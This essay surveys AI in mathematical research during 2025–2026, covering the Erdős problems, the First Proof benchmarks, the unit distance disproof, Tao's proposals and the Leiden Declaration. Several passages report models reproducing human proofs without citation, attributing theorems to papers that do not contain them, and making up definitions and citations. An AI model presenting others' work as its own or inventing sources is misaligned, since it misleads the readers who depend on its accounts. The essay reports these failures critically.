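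AlphaProof is a partial exception to the first point. When it trained on easier versions of a contest problem, each success changed the network and helped it with harder versions. It could build on partial progress this way, although the extra training was specific to one problem and could take hundreds of days of processor time. Forgetting is stronger evidence of a limit on learning than of a limit on understanding. A mathematician who could no longer form lasting memories might still follow a proof and see why it works, but would find it very hard to develop a theory over several months.

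Tao's distinction is therefore more useful for judging whether a model can carry out long research than for judging whether it understands a particular proof. An examiner could test that understanding by asking the model which step of its solution to Problem 5 fails when *k* is odd, or whether the argument still works for a slightly different sum, but Olympiad graders mark only the proof they receive.

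## Open problems become the test, October 2025 to August 2026

AI developers who wanted to test their models on unsolved problems found a large supply in the work of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and posed over a thousand problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, ErdosProblems.com, which gives each problem a page, a discussion thread and a label such as "open" or "solved". *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025.

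The list is also long enough to make a poor success rate look good. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich has pointed out that a system solving only 1% of a thousand problems still produces ten results. Someone who hears about those ten but not the 990 failures could easily conclude that the system usually succeeds.

In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. Many readers thought the model had solved them, but it had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched for a published solution without success. GPT-5's searches were still useful, since mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already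 solved.

New solutions followed within a few months. In January 2026 Tao judged that AI had solved Problem 728 more or less by itself, though people had proved similar results by similar methods. The problem concerns when some products of factorials divide others. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce that solution and three others, stresses that GPT-5.2 Pro's arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Some claims looked weaker on closer inspection. GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system, Aristotle, found a counterexample that settled Problem 397, but the problem turned out to be almost the same as a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO. Tao set up a public wiki to track AI's contributions to each problem.

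### Aletheia and the missing failures

In December 2025, Google DeepMind measured the success rate directly by running Aletheia, a research system built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. One part of Aletheia writes a proof, another checks it for mistakes, and a third revises it until it passes the check or the system stops trying. Aletheia returned 212 answers marked as possibly correct, and mathematicians could reach a verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős could not have intended, often a trivial one, and the other 13 solved the problem he meant.

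Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether those answers were new. They first thought that nine were, and had cut the number to five by January. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to four, or about 0.6% of the 700 problems. None of the four would make a research paper by itself. One of the other answers had already appeared as a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that it solved an Erdős problem. The team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. A proof checker cannot detect this, because it tests only whether a proof is valid.

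Figures like these are rare. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of human help. Tao complained about this in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave that July. Feng and colleagues reported their failure rate prominently on his advice. They also noted that claims about AI speeding up science rarely count the time people spend checking wrong answers.

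Aletheia's most substantial result came from outside the Erdős list. Tony Feng, one of the project's leaders, had worked with two other mathematicians on formulas in arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study whole numbers. The formulas contain constants called eigenweights, and the three had calculated some but did not know how to find them all. Aletheia worked out a general method without human help, using algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the three. An earlier DeepMind system with the same underlying model and similar computing time failed, so the cycle of checking and revising probably helped. Feng and colleagues rate the result as publishable but not a major advance, and say that Aletheia made no progress on most of the research problems they tried.

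### First Proof

The developer chose which of these results to publish. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, set a test that left less room for such selection. They posted ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already proved in at most five pages without publishing the proof, and released the answers eight days later. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the experiment covers only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the concepts. Most of the ten were lemmas, intermediate steps towards a larger result.

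The organizers did not run the systems or grade the answers, and participants disagreed about what counted. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported six correct solutions, counting the better of two runs on each problem, but neither run got all six right. In one run, Aletheia used a formula that holds only under certain finiteness conditions, the kind of detail that Paulson's formal chessboard proof had to spell out. Five of seven experts accepted the better proof of Problem 8; they agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much detail a proof needs. OpenAI announced six solutions that it thought were probably right. One soon proved wrong, and OpenAI admitted that people had guided the model but did not say how. The two companies' correct solutions covered eight of the ten problems, so the models could clearly prove some research lemmas,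 though it was much less clear how many they could prove without human help.

The second batch had stricter rules. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One system was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times to propose, criticize and rewrite proofs. Thirty experts refereed the answers as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

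| System | Problems passed, out of 10 | Cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, single prompt | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing proof, though only 17 of the 39 submissions passed. Technical faults affected Momus, and ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because of errors at OpenAI, so the table omits the cost of that attempt. The harnesses were expensive for what they added. Moonshot passed on the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, at about forty times the cost. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the ProofCouncil system's cost at about $350 a problem, against $12 for the plain model. It did, however, produce passing proofs of two problems that no other system solved. On one, about a randomly disturbed heat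 equation, its proof took a different route from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result.

Problem 2 shows how hard it is to tell whether a model understood an argument. Joining the ends of a paper strip after a half-twist makes a Möbius band, and Richard Schwartz had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he asked about a different kind of surface, so that a model couldn't just quote his theorem, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Two of them did not cite it, although they kept his labels *T*, *B*, *D* and *H*. Abouzaid and colleagues say that referees would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. But adapting a proof to a case it does not cover is also something people can do when they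 understand it.

Other submissions contained errors that someone who understood the problem would be unlikely to make. GPT-5.5 Pro was asked to prove a statement by Larry Guth about stretching four-dimensional boxes. It attributed an equivalent theorem to an earlier Guth paper that doesn't contain it, then deduced the statement from that theorem. Momus made up a definition and cited a paper written before the concept existed in that form. More often, a submission proved the routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest one, sometimes with the words "standard arguments". This makes errors difficult to spot. The mistake in one of GPT-5.5 Pro's proofs, which a non-expert could easily miss, was to cite a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere.

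Referees complained about the writing even when the mathematics was right. One submission explained even that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. None of the answers to two geometrical problems included a picture. One referee described a flawless proof of Problem 6 as the known human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". There were exceptions, including a GPT-5.5 Pro proof that the referees thought was perhaps slightly better written than a typical mathematician's. But a passing grade is little evidence of good explanation, because the organizers had told referees to pass any correct and comprehensible proof, however badly written.

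*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven in a third batch that October. The problems and the scoring had changed since June, so these numbers are only a rough measure of progress.

### The unit distance conjecture

In April 2026 Bloom published a list of ten major Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had concluded from the AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial. One of them asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, since each point away from the edge has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

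You can do better by choosing a larger distance on the grid as the unit and shrinking the whole picture afterwards. Because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², a point away from the edge has twelve others at distance 5, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids can use distances that arise in even more ways. Erdős showed in 1946 that this produces at least

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant *c* > 0. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *n*, but the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In precise terms, for every ε > 0 there are at most $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs once *n* is large enough. The best upper bound that anyone has proved is a constant times $n^{4/3}$, from 1984. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

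OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They show that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances.

The construction generalizes Erdős's grid. Write the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Dividing a number by its mirror image always gives a number of length 1, for example

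$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{(2+i)^2}{5} = \frac{3+4i}{5}.$$

The step (3, 4), of length 5, comes from splitting the prime 5 into the mirror-image factors 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. More factors of this kind give more steps of the same length. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the model, as Arul Shankar, one of the nine, describes it, fixed the primes and changed the number system.

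It used number fields, which mathematicians make by adding the solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The argument in its simplified form then runs as follows:

1. Choose a field in which one fixed prime, such as 101, splits into *f* mirror-image pairs of factors. The ways of choosing from these pairs multiply, so the number of possible steps of length 1 grows exponentially with *f*.
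2. Each number in the field has *f* complex values, much as a solution of *x*² = 2 can be √2 or −√2. Take the numbers with a fixed denominator whose values all lie within a fixed range. There are at most *A*ᶠ of them, for some constant *A*.
3. Plot only the first value of each number, as a point in the plane.
4. In these fields, a number with one value of length 1 has all its values of length 1. Adding such a number therefore moves every value by just one unit, and enough of the new points still belong to the set.

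If about *A*ᶠ points each have on average *B*ᶠ partners at distance 1, with *B* > 1, the number of pairs is about

$$\tfrac12 A^f B^f = \tfrac12\, n^{1 + \log B/\log A}.$$

*A* and *B* stay the same as *f* grows, so the extra part of the exponent no longer shrinks. This works only if, as the fields get larger, their numbers do not spread out too thinly and not too many combinations of factors are wasted. Theorems from the 1960s by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich provide an infinite tower of suitable fields.

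The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Will Sawin, another of the nine, soon raised it to 1.014114. Others have since used computers to search for better values, as in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

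### How original was it?

Most of the ingredients were old. Mathematicians had used the same towers of fields to design codes and pack spheres, and the way of finding numbers of length 1 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the field grow without limit while keeping the primes fixed. Sawin explains that people had missed it because the natural first step, trying Erdős's construction in any one other field, gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in fields of limited size and failed. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere.

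Bloom thought that to find the counterexample, a person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, doubt Erdős's conjecture, think other number fields were worth trying and know the theory of towers, a very unlikely combination. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. She may be right, but nobody had a reason to do that until the model had succeeded. According to Shankar, the model spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample, at one point writing "Number fields deserve a closer look," although most experts believed the conjecture.

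Gowers at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, which a computer might find by trying many things and getting lucky. To compare such results more exactly, he proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. A hint of *k* bits can be replaced by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. For the unit distance problem, he thought a few short hints would get an expert most of the way to the counterexample: look for a counterexample, generalize the grid, and let the fields grow while the primes stay small. He guessed that the 2010s proof of Erdős's related conjecture about distinct distances would need many more. Still, he would have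 recommended the AI's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he expected AI to soon solve problems that would be harder to explain away.

Gowers's measure compares proofs after people have understood them, when the right hints are easy to name. Erdős and many others worked on this problem for decades without finding those hints. Mathematicians, too, often make discoveries by combining known methods in a way nobody had thought worth trying, so the proof is good evidence that a model can have an original idea. It is much weaker evidence that models do so regularly because, as Wood points out, it doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

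*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) offers some evidence that the result was not pure luck. In the paper's experiment, a system using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, worked on the problem for 15 rounds and arrived at the same central construction. But the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI's success, when they already knew that a counterexample existed.

### What people did with the idea

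In Bloom's view, the disproof did teach mathematicians something about geometry, because it showed that deep number theory could produce unexpected arrangements of points, but it supplied no new geometric tools. The case that it was instructive grew stronger less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) refuted another conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. They say that the unit distance counterexample prompted them to try.

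The sum-product conjecture is about a finite set *A* of numbers, the set *A* + *A* of all sums of two members, and the set *AA* of all products of two members. Evenly spaced numbers such as {1, 2, 3, 4} have few different sums (7, compared with 9 products), while powers of 2 such as {1, 2, 4, 8} have few different products (7, compared with 10 sums). The conjecture was that no large set has both few sums and few products. More precisely, for every ε > 0, every large enough set *A* has at least $|A|^{2-\varepsilon}$ different sums or at least that many different products, where |*A*| is the number of members of *A*.

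Bloom and colleagues multiplied the members of two sets together, one that behaves like evenly spaced numbers and one that behaves like powers of 2. With ordinary numbers, this brings the number of sums and products only slightly below $|A|^2$, because powers of 2 spread out so fast that few fall in any given range. In number fields of growing size, far more numbers with the same multiplicative pattern fit into a fixed range. The resulting sets of real numbers have at most $|A|^{2-c}$ sums and $|A|^{2-c}$ products, for a fixed *c* > 0. The team estimates that *c* can be about 0.00000087.

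People supplied nearly all of this proof. They discussed ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which contributed one lemma that replaced a more complicated result. The lemma concerns units, the whole-number-like members of a field whose reciprocals are also whole-number-like. If every value of a unit *u* has size between about 0.62 and 1.62, then *u* is 1 or −1. The proof uses the expression *u*² + 1/*u*² − 2. All its values are at least 0 and less than 1, and their product is a whole number, so the product must be 0. Therefore *u*² = 1.

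The conjecture remains open for ordinary whole numbers, the case Erdős cared about most. In October, Lemley and Chew proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) that this kind of construction cannot produce a counterexample within any single field, so the growing fields are essential.

These results are a counterexample to the fear that machine proofs would be like the verdicts of Rav's PYTHIAGORA, true but useless to anyone who wants ideas. Sawin noticed that the model's argument, which used many primes, needed only one, and within days he and his colleagues had applied its main idea to another problem. They could do this partly because the proof was short. Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that the simplified argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

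Fewer people volunteer to check proofs for less famous problems. According to Tao, by August problem collections such as Bloom's site held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert volunteer to check them, and several of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to check them.

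## What is mathematics for? The argument of summer 2026

Models can now produce proofs faster than volunteers can check them, so mathematicians have to decide which proofs to read and what they hope to gain from reading them. Tao made this the subject of his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia and of a follow-up essay in August.

Until then, most of the public argument had been about what AI could do. Tao thinks that argument is hard to settle, partly because people confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true. He therefore assumes that AI tools will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks at a reasonable cost, and asks what mathematicians should want in that case. Readers don't have to believe or like this assumption. Tao compares the present with the years from about 1900 to 1930, when paradoxes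 such as Russell's forced mathematicians to write down axioms they had taken for granted. He thinks mathematicians now need to write down their values in the same way.

### Why one aim could stand for the others

Tao's list of aims includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training young mathematicians and making things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one aim usually brought progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often meant inventing a technique, which others then learned, taught and put into textbooks. Universities and prize committees could therefore reward solved problems and trust that the other benefits would follow.

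Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Solved problems were a good measure because a person rarely finds a hard proof without coming to understand the problem. But when a SAT solver proves the chessboard result in 65 million clauses, nobody learns about the colours. Tao expects AI to produce proofs without understanding on a much larger scale, for two reasons. The first is that generative AI is "ungrounded", meaning that it is optimised for output that looks satisfactory rather than output that has the property people want. (Training against Lean does tie a model's proofs to correctness, though not to insight.) The second is that AI companies profit from achievements they can advertise.

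Mathematicians had already met the problem in a project on sphere packing. In 2024 the student Sidharth Hariharan and the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska began to formalize Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack balls in eight dimensions. Avigad (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that volunteers joined them and that the team welcomed contributions from AI companies. Early in 2026 the team learned that one of these companies, Math Inc., had secretly finished the formal proof with its AI agent, Gauss. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so Avigad calls the formalization by itself "close to worthless". The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library others could use. They feared that if the company declared the project done, nobody would have a reason to tidy up the AI's long-winded code. Math Inc. has since agreed to share the credit and help improve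 the code.

### From a proof to a textbook

Tao begins with the simplest aim for problem solving, to solve as many problems as possible. He then extends this aim whenever he finds a way to meet it and still fail, and ends up with five stages.

| Stage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Generation: a person or a machine produces a proof | It may be wrong, like the many false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians have received by email |
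| Verification: an expert or a checker confirms it | Perhaps nobody understands it |
| Exposition: someone writes it up clearly | Other mathematicians may ignore it |
| Acceptance: others digest the result and use it | It may stay scattered across research papers |
| Canonicalization: the result enters the standard theory | Tao stops here, though he allows that the list may be too simple |

Canonicalization means stating a result in its natural generality and finding, in Tao's phrase, "its right proof rather than its first proof". For the chessboard puzzle, the right proof uses colours, and the natural statement covers every board with even sides. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports his point that engineers and physicists look for mathematics in textbooks,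 not in the latest papers. AI models learned much of their mathematics from the same textbooks.

Speeding up one stage does not speed up the others. Suppose models produce 1,000 proofs a year and referees can review 100. If the models double their output, the backlog grows by 1,900 a year instead of 900, and mathematicians absorb no more than before. Tao describes this as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, which leads to "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes and hiring rules date from the time of scarcity. He would give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs.

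Models that write better would relieve some of the pressure, but Tao warns that a proof can be too smooth. When a human author struggled with a step, the paper often shows it through an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use this "natural friction" to see where to slow down. A model may remove it along with the typing errors, so that every step looks equally easy. Tao's essay reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes that Tao made as a frustrated young reader. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out.

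This is the experience of one exceptionally able reader. Thurston's early papers were hard to read too, and he thought this had helped drive mathematicians out of his field. A model could also learn to mark the hard steps on purpose, but it would have to identify the steps that people find hard, which may differ from those that are hard for a model.

### A rule for proofs that nobody can explain

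Tao proposes that a result be published only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit. He considers a proof incomplete until a human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

The word "incomplete" means that the proof does not yet give mathematicians everything they want from it. It can't mean that the theorem is in doubt, because a formal check of the intended statement settles that. The rule also can't require a person to follow every step, since that would exclude the proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Appel, Haken and Hales could all explain why their calculations, if correct, were enough.

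One objection to this rule is that the people who prompt a model may be poorly qualified to explain what it finds. If they withhold a proof until they can give a talk on it, experts who could explain it won't see it. The unit distance disproof led to a second result within two weeks because people outside OpenAI could study it. The rule would do less harm if it applied only to journals and anyone could post a verified proof in a public registry. Tao's own list of useful new projects includes such a registry.

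Gowers raises a harder case in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post from July. He imagines that models solve most problems, formal checks confirm the answers, and a model will explain any proof in as much detail as a reader wants. Mathematicians could technically still follow Tao's rule, since anyone who had learned a proof from the model could give the talk, but people would no longer need to be the first to understand it. Gowers would be sad to lose the pleasure of struggling with a problem for months, but he finds it hard to argue that mathematics should go more slowly so that a tiny part of the population can enjoy it.

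He worries much more about the survival of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the books would remain, but it would take decades to learn to use them again. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States is making a strategic error by weakening the training of people who could understand what AI produces.

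This is a good reason to keep training mathematicians, but not to turn away a verified theorem in the meantime. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), thinks that if mathematics is valuable for discovering what is true, people should welcome truths that AI can confirm, whether or not anyone understands them. Kontorovich took nearly the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's panel discussion at the congress, *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), saying that theorems have no intrinsic value and matter only because mathematicians care about them. A public registry would suit both views, since it would make the truths available without giving anyone full credit for a proof that nobody could explain.

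### Definitions, concepts and stories

Tao's five stages begin when there is already something to prove. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) criticizes the stages for leaving out how people come up with a claim. Tao does say, however, that building theories matters at least as much as solving problems and needs its own analysis.

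In April, David Bessis, who left research in algebra to found a machine-learning company, recalled a result of his called Theorem 0.5 in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). The theorem was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove once the groundwork was in place. The hard part was to suspect that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist, and to find definitions that made it easy to express. Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal, but others have cited it dozens of times and its definitions appear in a 700-page book. He made his name with another paper, which used one of those definitions to prove a well-known conjecture. He calls the David who proved the conjecture "a social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

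Bessis blames an honour code that gives no credit for definitions, counts explaining against you, and awards the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems. G. H. Hardy, a leading number theorist of the early 20th century, described exposition as work for "second-rate minds". Bessis distinguishes "official math", the axioms and deductions, from "secret math", the intuitions that let people invent and use them. Theorems were a fair measure of secret math while only people could prove them. AI could therefore wreck the reward system but, as his subtitle puts it, "barely touch" mathematics itself.

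His example also shows why mathematicians came to count theorems. Anyone can propose a definition, and it is hard to tell whether it is good. The proof of the conjecture gave outsiders a reason to think that Bessis's definition was good. If AI makes theorems easy to prove, mathematicians will need another way to judge definitions, which his example does not provide.

Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, has asked whether machines would use the same concepts as people at all. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* (2025), discusses an Olympiad problem that AlphaProof solved. It asks for which positive whole numbers *a* and *b* the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* is the same for all large *n*. AlphaProof looked at remainders on division by *m* = *ab* + 1. An argument based on that choice can go as follows:

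1. Neither *a* nor *b* shares a factor with *m*, so there is a number *k* for which *aᵏ* and *bᵏ* both leave remainder 1.
2. Let *n* be one less than a multiple of *k*. Then *a*(*aⁿ* + *b*) = *aⁿ⁺¹* + *ab* leaves the same remainder as 1 − 1 = 0, so *m* divides *aⁿ* + *b*. In the same way, *m* divides *bⁿ* + *a*. It therefore divides the common divisor for these *n*, and so for all large *n*.
3. Now let *n* be a large multiple of *k*. Then *aⁿ* + *b* leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b*, so *ab* + 1 divides *b* + 1. This is possible only if *a* = 1. By the same reasoning *b* = 1, and this pair works, since the common divisor is always 2.

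Venkatesh had instead started with remainders on division by a prime number, and needed separate arguments for odd primes and for powers of 2. Number theorists habitually use primes because division then works much as it does in school algebra, but it can fail with other numbers. In a first draft of his solution, Venkatesh mistakenly divided in a case where division fails. A machine with a different kind of memory may not need the habit of using primes.

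He concludes that many concepts exist to make long arguments short enough for human minds to hold. Machines also save mental effort, so people may stop inventing concepts to save it. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and would not have bothered if a computer could have told him. He thinks the language of mathematics might eventually change so much that present and future mathematicians could barely understand each other. As an example of what people could lose, Kontorovich said that Gauss might never have noticed how the primes thin out if he had not calculated long tables by hand.

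*Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* discusses an earlier essay in which Venkatesh imagined a theorem-proving program called Alephzero that any mathematician could download, and asked how it would change mathematics over the next decade. Gowers replied in a talk at the Collège de France that a computer able to prove interesting theorems would have to judge for itself what was valuable. He thought its judgments, like people's, would reflect objective features of the network of mathematical statements. AlphaProof's choice of *ab* + 1 fits this view at least as well as Venkatesh's, because a number theorist can quickly see why it works.

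At the congress, Venkatesh questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He compared his own work to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. He explores a landscape and looks for an account of it that will interest his colleagues, and he usually knows what is right long before he has filled in the details. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed, and said that Fermat's Last Theorem is much more interesting than Goldbach's conjecture because it belongs to a long, rich story. (Rav had chosen Goldbach's conjecture as his example of a problem whose value lies in the methods it inspired.)

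Every major advance Vakil could think of fit this pattern. That may be because people can tell a good story about almost any advance afterwards, which would make storytelling a poor guide to what to work on next. Jaffe and Quinn had also warned in 1993 about fields that relied on persuasive accounts without complete proofs. Still, Venkatesh's view explains why people might go on doing mathematics after machines surpass them. He said that he met much better mathematicians when he arrived at graduate school and was happy to spend his life on the subject anyway.

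### Who decides what the tools are for

The number theorist Michael Harris of Columbia University is more suspicious of the companies. In *Knowledge Collapse*, a June essay for Boston Review, he describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which a proof, a diagram or a definition counts only if everyone is free to use it. AI companies, he argues, see mathematics as a step towards artificial general intelligence and as a trophy that attracts investors. He says they had no practical need for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since calculations had already confirmed it well enough for any commercial purpose.

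Harris also describes an email his department received in January from a firm called Handshake AI, which offered senior mathematicians $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read research papers. Harris calls this alienated labour in Marx's sense, because the mathematicians, who had previously given their work to each other, would produce results belonging to a client whose name they would presumably never learn.

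A company's motives don't determine the value of its results. Kontorovich agreed that AI companies value theorems as marketing, but expected the companies to leave mathematicians with a fantastic tool. OpenAI's unit distance disproof became a gift in Harris's sense, since anyone could read it and build on it. But the companies keep their training methods secret. Tao similarly complains that the makers of proprietary models mostly don't disclose the models' false starts, whereas human authors can help readers by describing theirs.

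Jeremy Avigad, who directs a publicly funded institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, wrote in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than people, and that mathematicians should "own" the technology instead of fighting it. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) responds to Tao's lecture. He is uneasy with the suggestion that people should hand theorem proving to the companies and then look for something meaningful in what remains. He says the race to settle famous conjectures is "sucking the air out of the room", and that mathematicians could also use SAT solvers, small neural networks and formal libraries to find patterns, search for unusual objects and explore equations.

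Avigad admits that these other uses have been far less successful, though companies have also spent far less on them. A more immediate obstacle is how mathematicians treat colleagues who use the new methods. They often have to publish in computer science, which does not count when they apply for jobs in mathematics, and many have left for AI companies. Avigad's proposal would therefore require departments to change whom they hire, much as Tao's and Bessis's would.

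He also sees a danger that the others mostly don't discuss. Universities employ mathematicians largely because engineers, scientists and business students need their courses. If those fields come to rely on AI without wanting to understand the mathematics, pure mathematicians will lose much of their support, however highly they value understanding.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries, including Gowers and Harris, met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss machines and mathematical research. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out on 2 June. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that he had perhaps never seen so much debate over so short a text. The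 International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Gizmodo counted more than 130 signatures on the first day, and by late July it had over 3,000.

The declaration contains 23 recommendations, besides a separate appeal to AI companies:

- *Eleven for individual mathematicians.* They should disclose their tools, take responsibility for correctness, credit their sources and help reviewers, for instance by supplying formal proofs where feasible. They should also consider whether a smaller or non-commercial tool would do, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary.
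- *Eight for mathematical organizations and non-profit funders.* These include setting rules for publishing, supporting public laboratories that are independent of industry, and opposing the use of papers as training data without consent. To keep proofs rigorous, organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI produces.
- *Four for policymakers.* They should strengthen authors' legal protections, regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing and consult experts instead of trusting press releases.

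Under the disclosure clause, authors should add a section to each paper listing the software and computing they used, and reviewers should also be open about their use of AI. Tao followed this clause in his essay, reporting that he used AI to search the literature, draw diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into a paper. The attribution clause says that because AI tools are bad at citing sources, the people who use them must actively look for the work behind a result, and should say so if they can't find it. This rule would have caught the First Proof submissions that adapted Schwartz's argument without citing him.

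The clause on authorship is harder to apply. It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not be given to automated systems. Gowers, who is glad that the declaration exists but did not sign it, asks what this means for the unit distance problem. People explained the disproof, but nobody has credited a person with finding it, and he thinks nobody should. People can take responsibility for a proof without deserving credit for finding it, so credit and responsibility need separate rules.

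In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman objects more broadly that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. This is a fair criticism of the demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, a demand Gowers also rejects. It applies less well to disclosure and attribution, because readers need both to judge what a model contributed, with or without journals.

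Gowers suggests a different way to share out credit. Suppose Person A gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and Person B works through the proof and explains it so that others can learn from it. He thinks Person B should get most of the credit, and that it would resemble the gratitude people feel towards someone who writes a beautiful textbook. But he also asks why a later version of ChatGPT couldn't write such a textbook too, tailored to each reader's tastes and background.

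## Navier–Stokes and the mathematicians' protest, September and October 2026

On 8 September 2026, less than two months after Tao's lecture in Philadelphia, OpenAI published a machine-made proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of them in 2000. Three days after OpenAI published the proof, 25 Fields medallists published a protest against the way AI companies were using mathematics.

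### What blow-up means

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, such as gravity. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a speck of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid does not compress.

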